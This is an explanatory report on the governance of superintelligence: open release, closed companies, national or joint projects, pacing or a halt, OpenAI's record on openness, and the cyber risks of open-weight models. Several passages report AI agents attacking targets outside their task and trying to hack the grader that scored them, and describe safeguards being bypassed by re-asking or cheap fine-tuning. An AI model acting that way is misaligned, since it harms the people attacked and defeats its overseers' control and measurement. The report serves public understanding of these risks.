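# Should superintelligence be developed openly, in secret, or more slowly by agreement?

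## What are the options?

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Nobody has built it yet, but several of the largest AI companies intend to. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves disagree about how to proceed, or whether to proceed at all for now. Some want developers to publish their models, some want the work done quickly and in secret, and others want everyone to agree to slow down or stop.

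### The basic ideas

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, describes superintelligence as systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. A system that was better than the best mathematicians at mathematics, the best chemists at designing drugs and the best lawyers at arguing cases would be much closer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. It suggests that superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Many proposals are about AGI, because the people making them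 expect superintelligence to follow soon after it.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the US government's preferred term for AI in general, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). "SI" in a US government document may therefore refer to an ordinary chatbot.

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In closed development, the developer keeps both weights and methods from outsiders. Whoever has the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission, and can also alter it, for instance by training away its refusal to help with weapons. A company can cut off a customer who misuses a model on the company's own servers, but it can't recall weights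 that someone has downloaded.

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, and it is much harder to copy than a file. Engineers often count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. By 2025 about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the first of them GPT-4, according to the *Summary* of a draft treaty on superintelligence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly what a well-funded university lab has, cost about $500,000 by MIRI's estimate. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they would need around twenty years at full speed to reach 10²⁵. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time, therefore takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which is why many plans for slowing AI down start with the chips.

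Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment. He thinks one could arrive within 6–12 months and take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

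The last idea is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. Suppose a model finds a way to train the next model in half the time. The next model is better at research, so it finds an even bigger saving, and so on. If this loop ran fast enough, the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. But the loop might also run into delays. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

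*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei describes AI self-improvement as a spectrum. At the mundane end, AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data. At the far end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervening in the process or understanding it. Amodei says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

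### Openness, speed and the number of projects

Secrecy, speed and centralisation are separate choices, though people often argue about them as if they were one. A government could run a single project slowly, and a dozen companies could go as fast as they can while keeping secrets from each other. Comparisons with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, encourage people to treat the three as one choice, because that programme was secret, hurried and under one command.

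Openness describes who gets to see or hold what, and it comes in degrees. A company can keep its model's weights secret and still admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. It can also let a billion people use a model without giving any of them the weights. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg praises open models, but much of what he promises is wide *access*: a personal agent for everyone, free versions for billions of people, and an auction for those who want to pay for more compute.

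Speed is how quickly capabilities grow, and a developer can choose different speeds now and later. It might hurry now to have time to spare at the most dangerous stage. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, explains the reasoning: a bigger American lead over China would let the United States go more slowly later, so speeding up could reduce racing (cutting caution or raising speed for fear that a rival will get there first). Forethought is far from sure that this would work. China might speed up in response, and a government that had justified its project by the need to beat China might find it politically hard to stop and wait.

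The options also differ in the number of projects. Merging several companies' efforts into one would end the competition between them, though teams inside the merged project could still compete. It would also leave fewer outsiders with the expertise to notice if something went wrong.

The three choices constrain each other. Once a developer releases the weights of a powerful model, it no longer decides how many projects there are, because anyone with enough compute can build on the model. A halt is hard to combine with openly publishing methods for training more capable systems. Still, it helps to consider what any proposal implies for each choice separately. The table gives the usual version of six proposals, all of which have variants.

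| Proposal | How open? | How fast? | How many projects? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open release | Anyone can download the weights; sometimes the methods are public too | As fast as developers can go | Many, in any country |
| Competing closed companies | Weights and key methods secret; companies sell access | Competition sets the pace | Several |
| One national project | Secret, with state security | Usually fast, perhaps slower once well ahead | One in the country or alliance |
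| Joint international project | Shared among member governments, closed to others | Members decide together | One shared project |
| Pacing | Weights can stay secret; outside evaluators check | Slower, with limits on self-improvement | Several, under common rules |
| Halt | Restrictions on dangerous research; inspectors see more | No progress towards superintelligence until conditions are met | None building it |

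Supporters of open release hope that people with equally strong tools will keep each other in check. In his essay, Zuckerberg imagines that one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win in court while being in the wrong, but that if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He fears a world in which a few people, companies or governments, or the AI itself, hold all the power.

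The case for competing closed companies rests on the hope that they will compete on safety as well as sales. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He fears authoritarian states building powerful AI first, and grants that commercial pressure towards carelessness is "very real".

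Supporters of a single national project hope to combine a country's chips and talent under government-grade security, because they fear that a rival state will build superintelligence first or steal the weights. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Supporters of a joint international project worry that one state or company will otherwise gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A joint project would try to remove the reason for a race, since governments have less cause to fear a project they own together. This option is less developed than the others. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes itself as closer to work in progress, although Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft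 treaty in plain English.

Pacing and a halt would both give people more time to make AI safe. Supporters of pacing hope that even an extra year or two would let safety research catch up, and fear that self-improving AI will otherwise outrun anyone's ability to control it. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Supporters of a halt think that paced development would still be too fast. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 would leave the driver in danger, so the driver has to stop. After reading Amodei's November follow-up, Häggström decided that 85 would have been a fairer number for the slower speed. Supporters of a halt hope it would allow enough time to learn how to build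 such machines safely, but fear that an agreement will come too late or that somebody will cheat.

Some people would try several of these options in sequence. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He would then negotiate an international slowdown, and would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, going as slowly as possible without losing.

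### The harms on each side

Four harms come up again and again in these arguments, and an option that reduces one of them often makes another worse.

Accidents from misaligned AI range from the Hugging Face break-in to humanity permanently losing control or dying out. Estimates of the risk differ enormously, and the choice between options depends heavily on them. MIRI holds that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this is possible too, but only after many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China would allow without an agreement.

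A model that follows instructions correctly can still be misused by someone who wants to shut down a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon. For this risk, the weights matter most, because anyone who holds them can remove the safeguards.

People who worry mainly about accidents are more likely to underrate concentrated power than any other harm. Forethought describes how a small group with privileged access to the most advanced systems could seize permanent control of a country, perhaps with the help of models built with secret loyalties. Having many developers makes this harder, but it also gives thieves more places to steal weights from and developers more rivals to race against.

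Benefits could also be lost or delayed, and for some people the delay would be fatal. Amodei, who argues for a slowdown, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. Even benefits that exist may not reach people if a single project has no competitor, because it would have little reason to sell its best systems cheaply.

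Someone most concerned about accidents will lean towards pacing or a halt, while someone most concerned about concentrated power will be suspicious of any plan that leaves one body in charge, including the body that enforces a halt. Forethought asks, without claiming to know, whether we should prefer a world where the United States is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship. Rendall and colleagues would add the risk of war, because states that fear a sudden shift in power may be quick to use force in a crisis.

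### Who holds which position in December 2026

Several company leaders support pacing. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but does not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) names Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk among those who said that development needs to slow down. Earlier in September, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws had called for an agreed pacing framework in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). Zuckerberg wants wide distribution without slower innovation,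 although Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement. The Future of Life Institute and MIRI want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and the institute's petition has 71,390 signatures. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The Trump administration wants to stay ahead. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms to the companies as to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported on 30 September that six firms had signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), though Amodei credits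 the White House with steps towards an incident hotline between the two countries. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

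## Which parts of AI development can be open, and what does each do?

A developer can publish its safety research but keep its code secret, or publish its code but not its plans. Bostrom (2016), a philosopher then at Oxford, considered these choices separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He knew of no earlier academic work on the question and called his analysis preliminary. OpenAI had just been founded with a promise to share its research, and its record since then is a rough test of his expectations.

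### Six things a developer might share

Bostrom considers scientific ideas together with source code, the programs people write to train and run a model. In the short run he favours sharing both, because they cost almost nothing to copy and sharing lets more people use them. In the long run he worries that sharing them would leave several developers closely matched as they approach superintelligence. Whether to share therefore depends partly on how far off superintelligence is. If it is far off, anything a lab publishes today will probably have spread before it arrives anyway, so publishing does little harm.

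He says much the same about data, but adds that sharing it raises privacy problems. Many data sets help with only one application, so releasing them does little for research in general. It is harder to judge how much sharing data would make a race closer, because that depends on which data turn out to be critical.

He says openness about safety techniques seems "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't give away too much else. That condition could matter a lot in practice, since a detailed account of how to control a model may reveal how the model works.

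Openness about capabilities has benefits and risks. If a developer says what its systems can do and what it expects next, the public can prepare, and a government can see when it would need to step in. But rivals may hurry if they learn how close the others are. Bostrom cites a simple model in which this knowledge raises the risk even when the disclosure contains nothing that helps anyone build AI.

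He generally welcomes openness about goals, including how a project governs itself. Such openness helps projects whose goals many people like, and rivals who expect to gain from another project's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, suggested splitting the code further. A lab could publish the objective function, which defines what training aims at, and withhold the code that does the optimising. The public could then check whether the aim was a good one. This check has proved less useful for later language models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019. Its objective, to predict the next word, was public, but people could infer almost nothing from it about whether the model would write a recipe or propaganda.

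### How sharing could cost safety

Bostrom's main worry starts with the differences between developers in algorithms, compute and data. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in compute and data, so more of them end up near the frontier and the leader's advantage shrinks.

Bostrom gives the example of a system that takes six months of extra work to make safe after everything else is finished. Some safety work may have to wait that long because it depends on the details of the finished system. A leader who is nine months ahead can do the work and still launch first, but one who is only two months ahead may be overtaken by a less careful developer. The same problem arises if safety makes the system worse. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it without risking being overtaken.

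Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one is reckless. As an invented example, each rival might have a 10% chance of skipping the safety work, independently of the others. The chance that at least one skips it would then be 27% with three rivals and 88% with twenty. Agreeing to hold back also gets harder as the number of parties grows.

Bostrom puts much less weight on the possibility that openness speeds up research. He expects the effect to be modest, and a rule forcing companies to be open might even slow them down, since they would gain less from new ideas. Still, any extra speed would probably help capabilities more than safety, because safety researchers already share most of their work.

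### Who gains influence, and who can help

A closer race makes it less likely that one small group captures all the benefits of superintelligence. Bostrom counts this in favour of openness, but he doesn't think openness always favours larger groups over smaller ones. He illustrates why with a toy model in which building the AI takes *k* key ideas. If one researcher finds a given idea at rate *r*, the probability of finding it within *y* years is p = 1 − e⁻ʳʸ. For a group of *n* researchers, it is q = 1 − e⁻ʳⁿʸ. If both work in secret, and each has to find every idea without learning any from the other, the group is (q/p)ᵏ times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

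If r × y is 0.1, a group of ten is about 6.6 times as likely as a loner to find one idea, but about 13,000 times as likely to find five. If everyone publishes and only the last idea is missing, the loner has a much better chance. Openness could therefore help a tiny group win if ideas are the bottleneck. If compute is the bottleneck, openness favours whoever can pay for compute, mostly existing governments and large companies. Bostrom didn't know which would be the bottleneck.

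Bostrom also doubts that many independent powers would be safe. Somebody might invent a germ that is cheap to make and very expensive to defend against, and if enough independent powers had it, one of them would eventually release it. A world that could make and enforce decisions together might prevent this, but openness makes such a world less likely. Many AIs would not necessarily keep each other in check either. Developers who share code may build AIs with the same flaw, and the AIs might compete with each other without doing humans any good, just as competition among humans did little for the other hominid species.

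He is more hopeful about outside help. Outsiders could improve capabilities as well as safety, but he thinks safety may gain more. A developer soon finds out if its system can't do a task, but it can go on believing the system is safe until something goes wrong. People with no stake in the project may be better at noticing that it isn't safe. They may also care more about safety, because everyone benefits from it and no single company can capture the reward. This argument supports letting outsiders study a model and question a company's plans, which doesn't require giving everybody the code.

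Whether openness is good overall depends on whose lives count. Nearly 1% of the people now alive die each year, so if only they count, and superintelligence could greatly extend lives, speed matters a lot. They would also have a selfish reason to prefer a close race, which could spread the benefits more widely. A future civilisation would probably be so rich that, for any one person, a small share would be nearly as good as a large one and far better than nothing. If future generations count equally, avoiding extinction matters far more than avoiding a few years' delay, and Bostrom judges a closer race harmful on balance. Counting only people now alive makes openness easier to defend but doesn't settle the question, because they would die in a catastrophe too.

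### The argument over OpenAI's founding promise

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. In the copy that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI hoped AI would be distributed as broadly "as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page now reads "as possible". Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's two chairmen, went further in an interview, saying that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Asked about villains, he said that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, much as most people are good and contain the few who aren't.

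The blogger Scott Alexander quoted that interview six days later in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and thought it missed the main danger. He worried less that a villain would control a superintelligence than that nobody could. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is quicker, so Dr. Good can win only if he starts with an advantage, such as having the best researchers. If he posts his discoveries online, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on an untested AI, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace. Alexander's argument relied heavily on a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from weak to superhuman AI. He accepted that OpenAI's plan made more sense if progress was slow and AI was easy to control.

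Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the first human-level AI would need more computing power than most institutions had, which made a sudden jump unlikely and a project hard to hide. He also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good if he worked in secret. Goertzel, in *Transparent AGI* (2016), thought the answer depended on what AGI turned out to be. If it rested on one simple trick, the case for keeping it secret was reasonable. If it was a sprawling system that took years to build, departing employees would spread the secrets anyway, and a large and varied community would build something more robust.

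On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival lab DeepMind, sent Alexander's post to Elon Musk, OpenAI's other chairman, and asked for his counter-arguments. The exchange, a court document reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026), contains none. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the post without disputing it. Musk answered "Yup" when Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes".

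Other founders had similar reservations. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed in November 2015, before the launch, that OpenAI should need its board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. So OpenAI publicly promised considerably more openness than its founders planned in private.

Bostrom described a problem with this kind of plan in his paper. If a lab can benefit from openness early on and close later, its early openness can't reassure anyone that it will share superintelligence.

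### From GPT-2 to open-weight models

OpenAI also had a financial reason to become less open. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders realised in early 2017 how much compute AGI would take, and concluded that they needed billions of dollars a year and a for-profit company to raise the money. OpenAI published this account in response to a lawsuit in which Musk called the company a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that Musk had agreed to less openness, but the 2016 emails support that claim.

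In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that it would publish less because of safety and security concerns, while sharing safety research would become more important. This is close to Bostrom's division. The first big test came in February 2019, when OpenAI described GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. It published a technical paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full weights, the training code and the data, because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. In May it adopted "staged release", releasing larger versions one at a time so that people could study the effects of each. The first version had 124 million parameters, and the last, released in November, had 1.5 billion.

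Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the academic reaction to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as largely negative. Some critics thought OpenAI wanted publicity. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that withholding the model stopped independent researchers from studying the risks OpenAI was worried about, while powerful actors could build their own.

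By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also held back their largest models, and nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. By November, somebody had released larger models. OpenAI then released the full GPT-2 and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Before that release, four research institutions had studied the full model under agreements with OpenAI, and one of them showed that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda for their cause. Outsiders could therefore do useful safety work before the public had the weights, as Bostrom had hoped, but OpenAI decided which outsiders got access.

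OpenAI became much more secretive after that. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, training data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since GPT-2, but did not release their training data. In 2026 it signed an open letter in favour of open weights, according to Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

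### Which predictions have held?

Bostrom was right that a promise of openness is weak if the openness can be reversed. OpenAI did roughly what Sutskever had proposed, and its founding announcement did not prevent this.

Hibbard was closer than Alexander to being right about the bottleneck. Compute turned out to matter enormously, as Alexander now acknowledges. He says he objected to OpenAI's early plan because he assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could run a frontier lab. People who download a model today can use it, but most can't afford to train a better one. This makes it less likely that a loner in a garage will build superintelligence, and so far it fits Bostrom's compute-limited case, in which openness favours those who are already rich and powerful. Hibbard may still be wrong about takeoff, because AI that automates research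 could produce a sudden jump inside a company that has the compute.

Bostrom's list also omits weights. He discussed code, science and data, but a trained model is none of these. OpenAI could publish the weights of its 2025 models without publishing how it made them, which gives users a good deal of freedom and helps rivals less than publishing the full method would.

The evidence on his central claim, that sharing narrows the lead, is less clear. GPT-2 seems to support it, since OpenAI published the science but withheld the weights, and other groups caught up within about six months. But they might have caught up without the published science, because GPT-2 was mostly a scaled-up version of an earlier model. The groups' restraint also ended much as he would have expected, when somebody released a larger model, though the stakes were low and nobody had to give up a chance at superintelligence.

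But OpenAI's later secrecy hasn't given it a comfortable lead. Bostrom and Goertzel both noted that people take ideas with them when they change jobs. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, is now at Anthropic, a direct competitor. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early critique, blamed OpenAI for sharing results that helped new rivals. It also blamed OpenAI simply for becoming a credible competitor to DeepMind, which a lab can do without publishing anything.

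Alexander says the best open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed models, and that the gap has held for several years. If that is right, the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example would use up the whole lead over open models, and closed rivals may be closer than that.

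## Does releasing model weights make advanced AI safer or more dangerous?

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of that model, and most arguments for and against release start from this fact. After OpenAI released the full GPT-2, for example, it could still watch what people did with the model, but it could no longer withhold any of it.

### What a release changes

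The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a model's weights are released, the developer can no longer monitor how people use it or fix a weak safeguard in every copy.

The developer's loss of control also benefits users. They can run the model without sending their data to anyone, train it further for their own purposes, and pay only for the compute. The developer can't change the model or take it away from them. Researchers can also study the weights directly, and AISI has a team whose safety research partly depends on this.

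Training away a model's refusals can be cheap. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of compute for GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) announced in August 2026.

Often an attacker doesn't need to alter the weights. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after the testers asked again a few times. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so it has a reason to publicise this, but government testers have found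 much the same with other Chinese models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the safeguards of GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help build cyberattacks. AISI thinks combining several protections could reduce the risk, though no current approach guarantees safety.

A released model can also become more capable with further training. Z.ai writes on the model page for *GLM-5.3* that it built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2, and that every improvement came from further training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai says this ability grew faster than it expected. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so anyone with enough skill, data and money could have tried the same thing. Tests on the day of release therefore can't show the most a model will eventually be able to do.

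### The marginal-risk test

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed looking at the marginal risk of releasing a model, meaning the harm that the release adds to what people could do anyway. Showing that criminals could use an open model doesn't establish this risk, since they can also use search engines, ordinary hacking tools and closed models.

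*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing how much risk an open model adds. For phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords, an assessor would first specify who is sending the emails and to whom. They would then ask how much phishing there would be without open models, and how well spam filters and other defences already cope. Next, they would look for evidence of what the open model adds, ask how hard the extra emails would be to stop, and state how uncertain the findings are. If closed chatbots already write convincing phishing emails for anyone who asks, and filters catch most of them, the release adds little risk.

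In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that there was too little research to say how much open models added to the risk of cyberattacks, bioweapons and other misuse. They thought people disagreed partly because different people had studied different parts of the risk. Someone who has only tested what a model can do will be more worried than someone who has only looked at the defences against misuse.

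The evidence on cyberattacks is now much better, but comparing open models with closed ones still requires care. A closed model may be just as good at hacking but refuse to do it, or its developer may notice and ban the user. An open model with the same skill can therefore add a lot of risk even though it adds no new ability.

### How far behind are open models?

How much a release adds depends on how long ago closed models reached the same level. Several groups have measured this lag by matching an open model with a closed model that performed about as well and comparing their release dates.

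AISI did this with 70 short hacking tasks, ranging in difficulty from suitable for a technically minded beginner to requiring an expert. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this network as a closed model from November 2025. AISI trusts this second result less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

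The research group Epoch AI maintains an index that combines many tests into one score for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 tests, found a considerably longer lag on tests whose questions were private. Developers may train on public tests, deliberately or not, which would make their models look better than they are.

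| Source | Kind of test | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, on models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
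| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

All these figures compare released models. Companies also use models internally before releasing them, so the public is further behind the labs than the table shows.

Averages can also hide a large gap between models on the hardest tasks. In July 2026 the British and American testers examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before Moonshot was due to release its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the network attack test "The Last Ones", against 28.5 for the best American models. When tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the best models took full control of the program on about 20, and Kimi K3 on none. But Kimi K3 did complete the whole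 network attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and a deliberate way in, so this is evidence of danger to small, badly protected organisations, but much weaker evidence about well-defended ones.

GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap a few weeks later. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself, and had given it only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues say GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind. The House committees concluded that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in hacking. This may be a little too strong, since Epoch AI estimates a gap of 6–7 months for GLM-5.3 itself. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's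 *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Defenders have much less than a year, whether the gap is five months or seven.

### What attackers have done with open models

On 22 September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, while attacks hadn't risen to match. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attacks using AI had increased sharply since September.

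The attackers were mostly using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model search a network for weaknesses and try them one after another. Security professionals had built these to test their own defences. The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of these programs, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers, so attackers can use closed models too. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

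The House committees describe a similar case in South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

Even so, the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though attacks by future tools may be harder to detect. So the added harm so far comes from attacks being faster, more persistent and cheaper. Within minutes, attackers can now find a forgotten password or an unprotected server that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

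An experiment by Epoch AI suggests that this may get worse. When programmers fix a flaw in Firefox, they publish the corrected code before most users receive the update. Anyone who studies the correction can work out the flaw and attack people who haven't updated. In the experiment, GLM-5.3 used these corrections to write attacks for six releases of Firefox. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim. Software makers could deliver updates faster, but not all of them will manage it.

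By the marginal-risk test, open models have probably made cyberattacks cheaper and more common. Nobody has worked out how much of the increase comes from open models and how much from stolen access to closed ones. The case for a large added risk is strongest for models like GLM-5.3, because equivalent closed models were available only to people the closed models' developers trusted.

### The case for release

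Open models make powerful AI much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lower prices help attackers, but they also help hospitals, schools and small companies. Closed developers also have to keep their prices down when customers can switch to an open model that is almost as good.

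Released weights also allow research that a developer might not welcome. A company can refuse access to a critic or forbid certain experiments, but it can't do this to someone who has downloaded the model. A researcher can train a copy to misbehave and test which safety methods detect the misbehaviour, or check whether another team's results hold up on exactly the same model. But having the weights doesn't mean anybody understands them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in an overview of the early debate that outsiders may also need the training data to explain what a model does.

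Supporters also hope that defenders will outnumber attackers. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, agents running on a closed model from OpenAI, a safety-conscious American company, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to help stop them. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

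Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. David Chismon of the NCSC likewise says defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, and expects attackers to benefit more in the short term. Defenders can also get a head start without a public release. Anthropic says the people it trusted with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, though this approach depends on Anthropic choosing the right people.

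The most important argument for release is that it could prevent one company, or the government that controls it, from having the only very capable AI. Whoever had sole control could deny the AI to a newspaper or an opposition party while using it to run surveillance, write propaganda and do the work of officials who might refuse an illegal order. Laws might restrain them, but the people enforcing those laws would have worse tools. If many others have a comparable model that nobody can switch off, courts, journalists and smaller countries have a better chance of resisting, without having to rely on the good character of whoever owns the servers.

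CSET quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought the near-term danger of a few closed systems controlling what everyone reads was considerably greater than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open ones. People who think that misaligned AI is unlikely and that governments and companies often abuse power have good reason to agree.

An open model weakens a monopoly but doesn't make everyone equal. The owner of a closed model is still months ahead and may have a hundred thousand chips, while a newspaper has eight. CSET warned that many people lack the compute and data to make good use of open weights. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the best models from a year or less before. Access to such models is a check on a company that abuses its position over several years, but a much weaker one on a group that could seize power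 in a few months.

### Who releases the best open models now?

CSET wrote its overview after the White House issued an order on AI in October 2023. Most open development was then happening in the United States and allied countries, and CSET expected Meta to keep releasing models. CSET worried that China would use American open models to get around limits on its access to chips.

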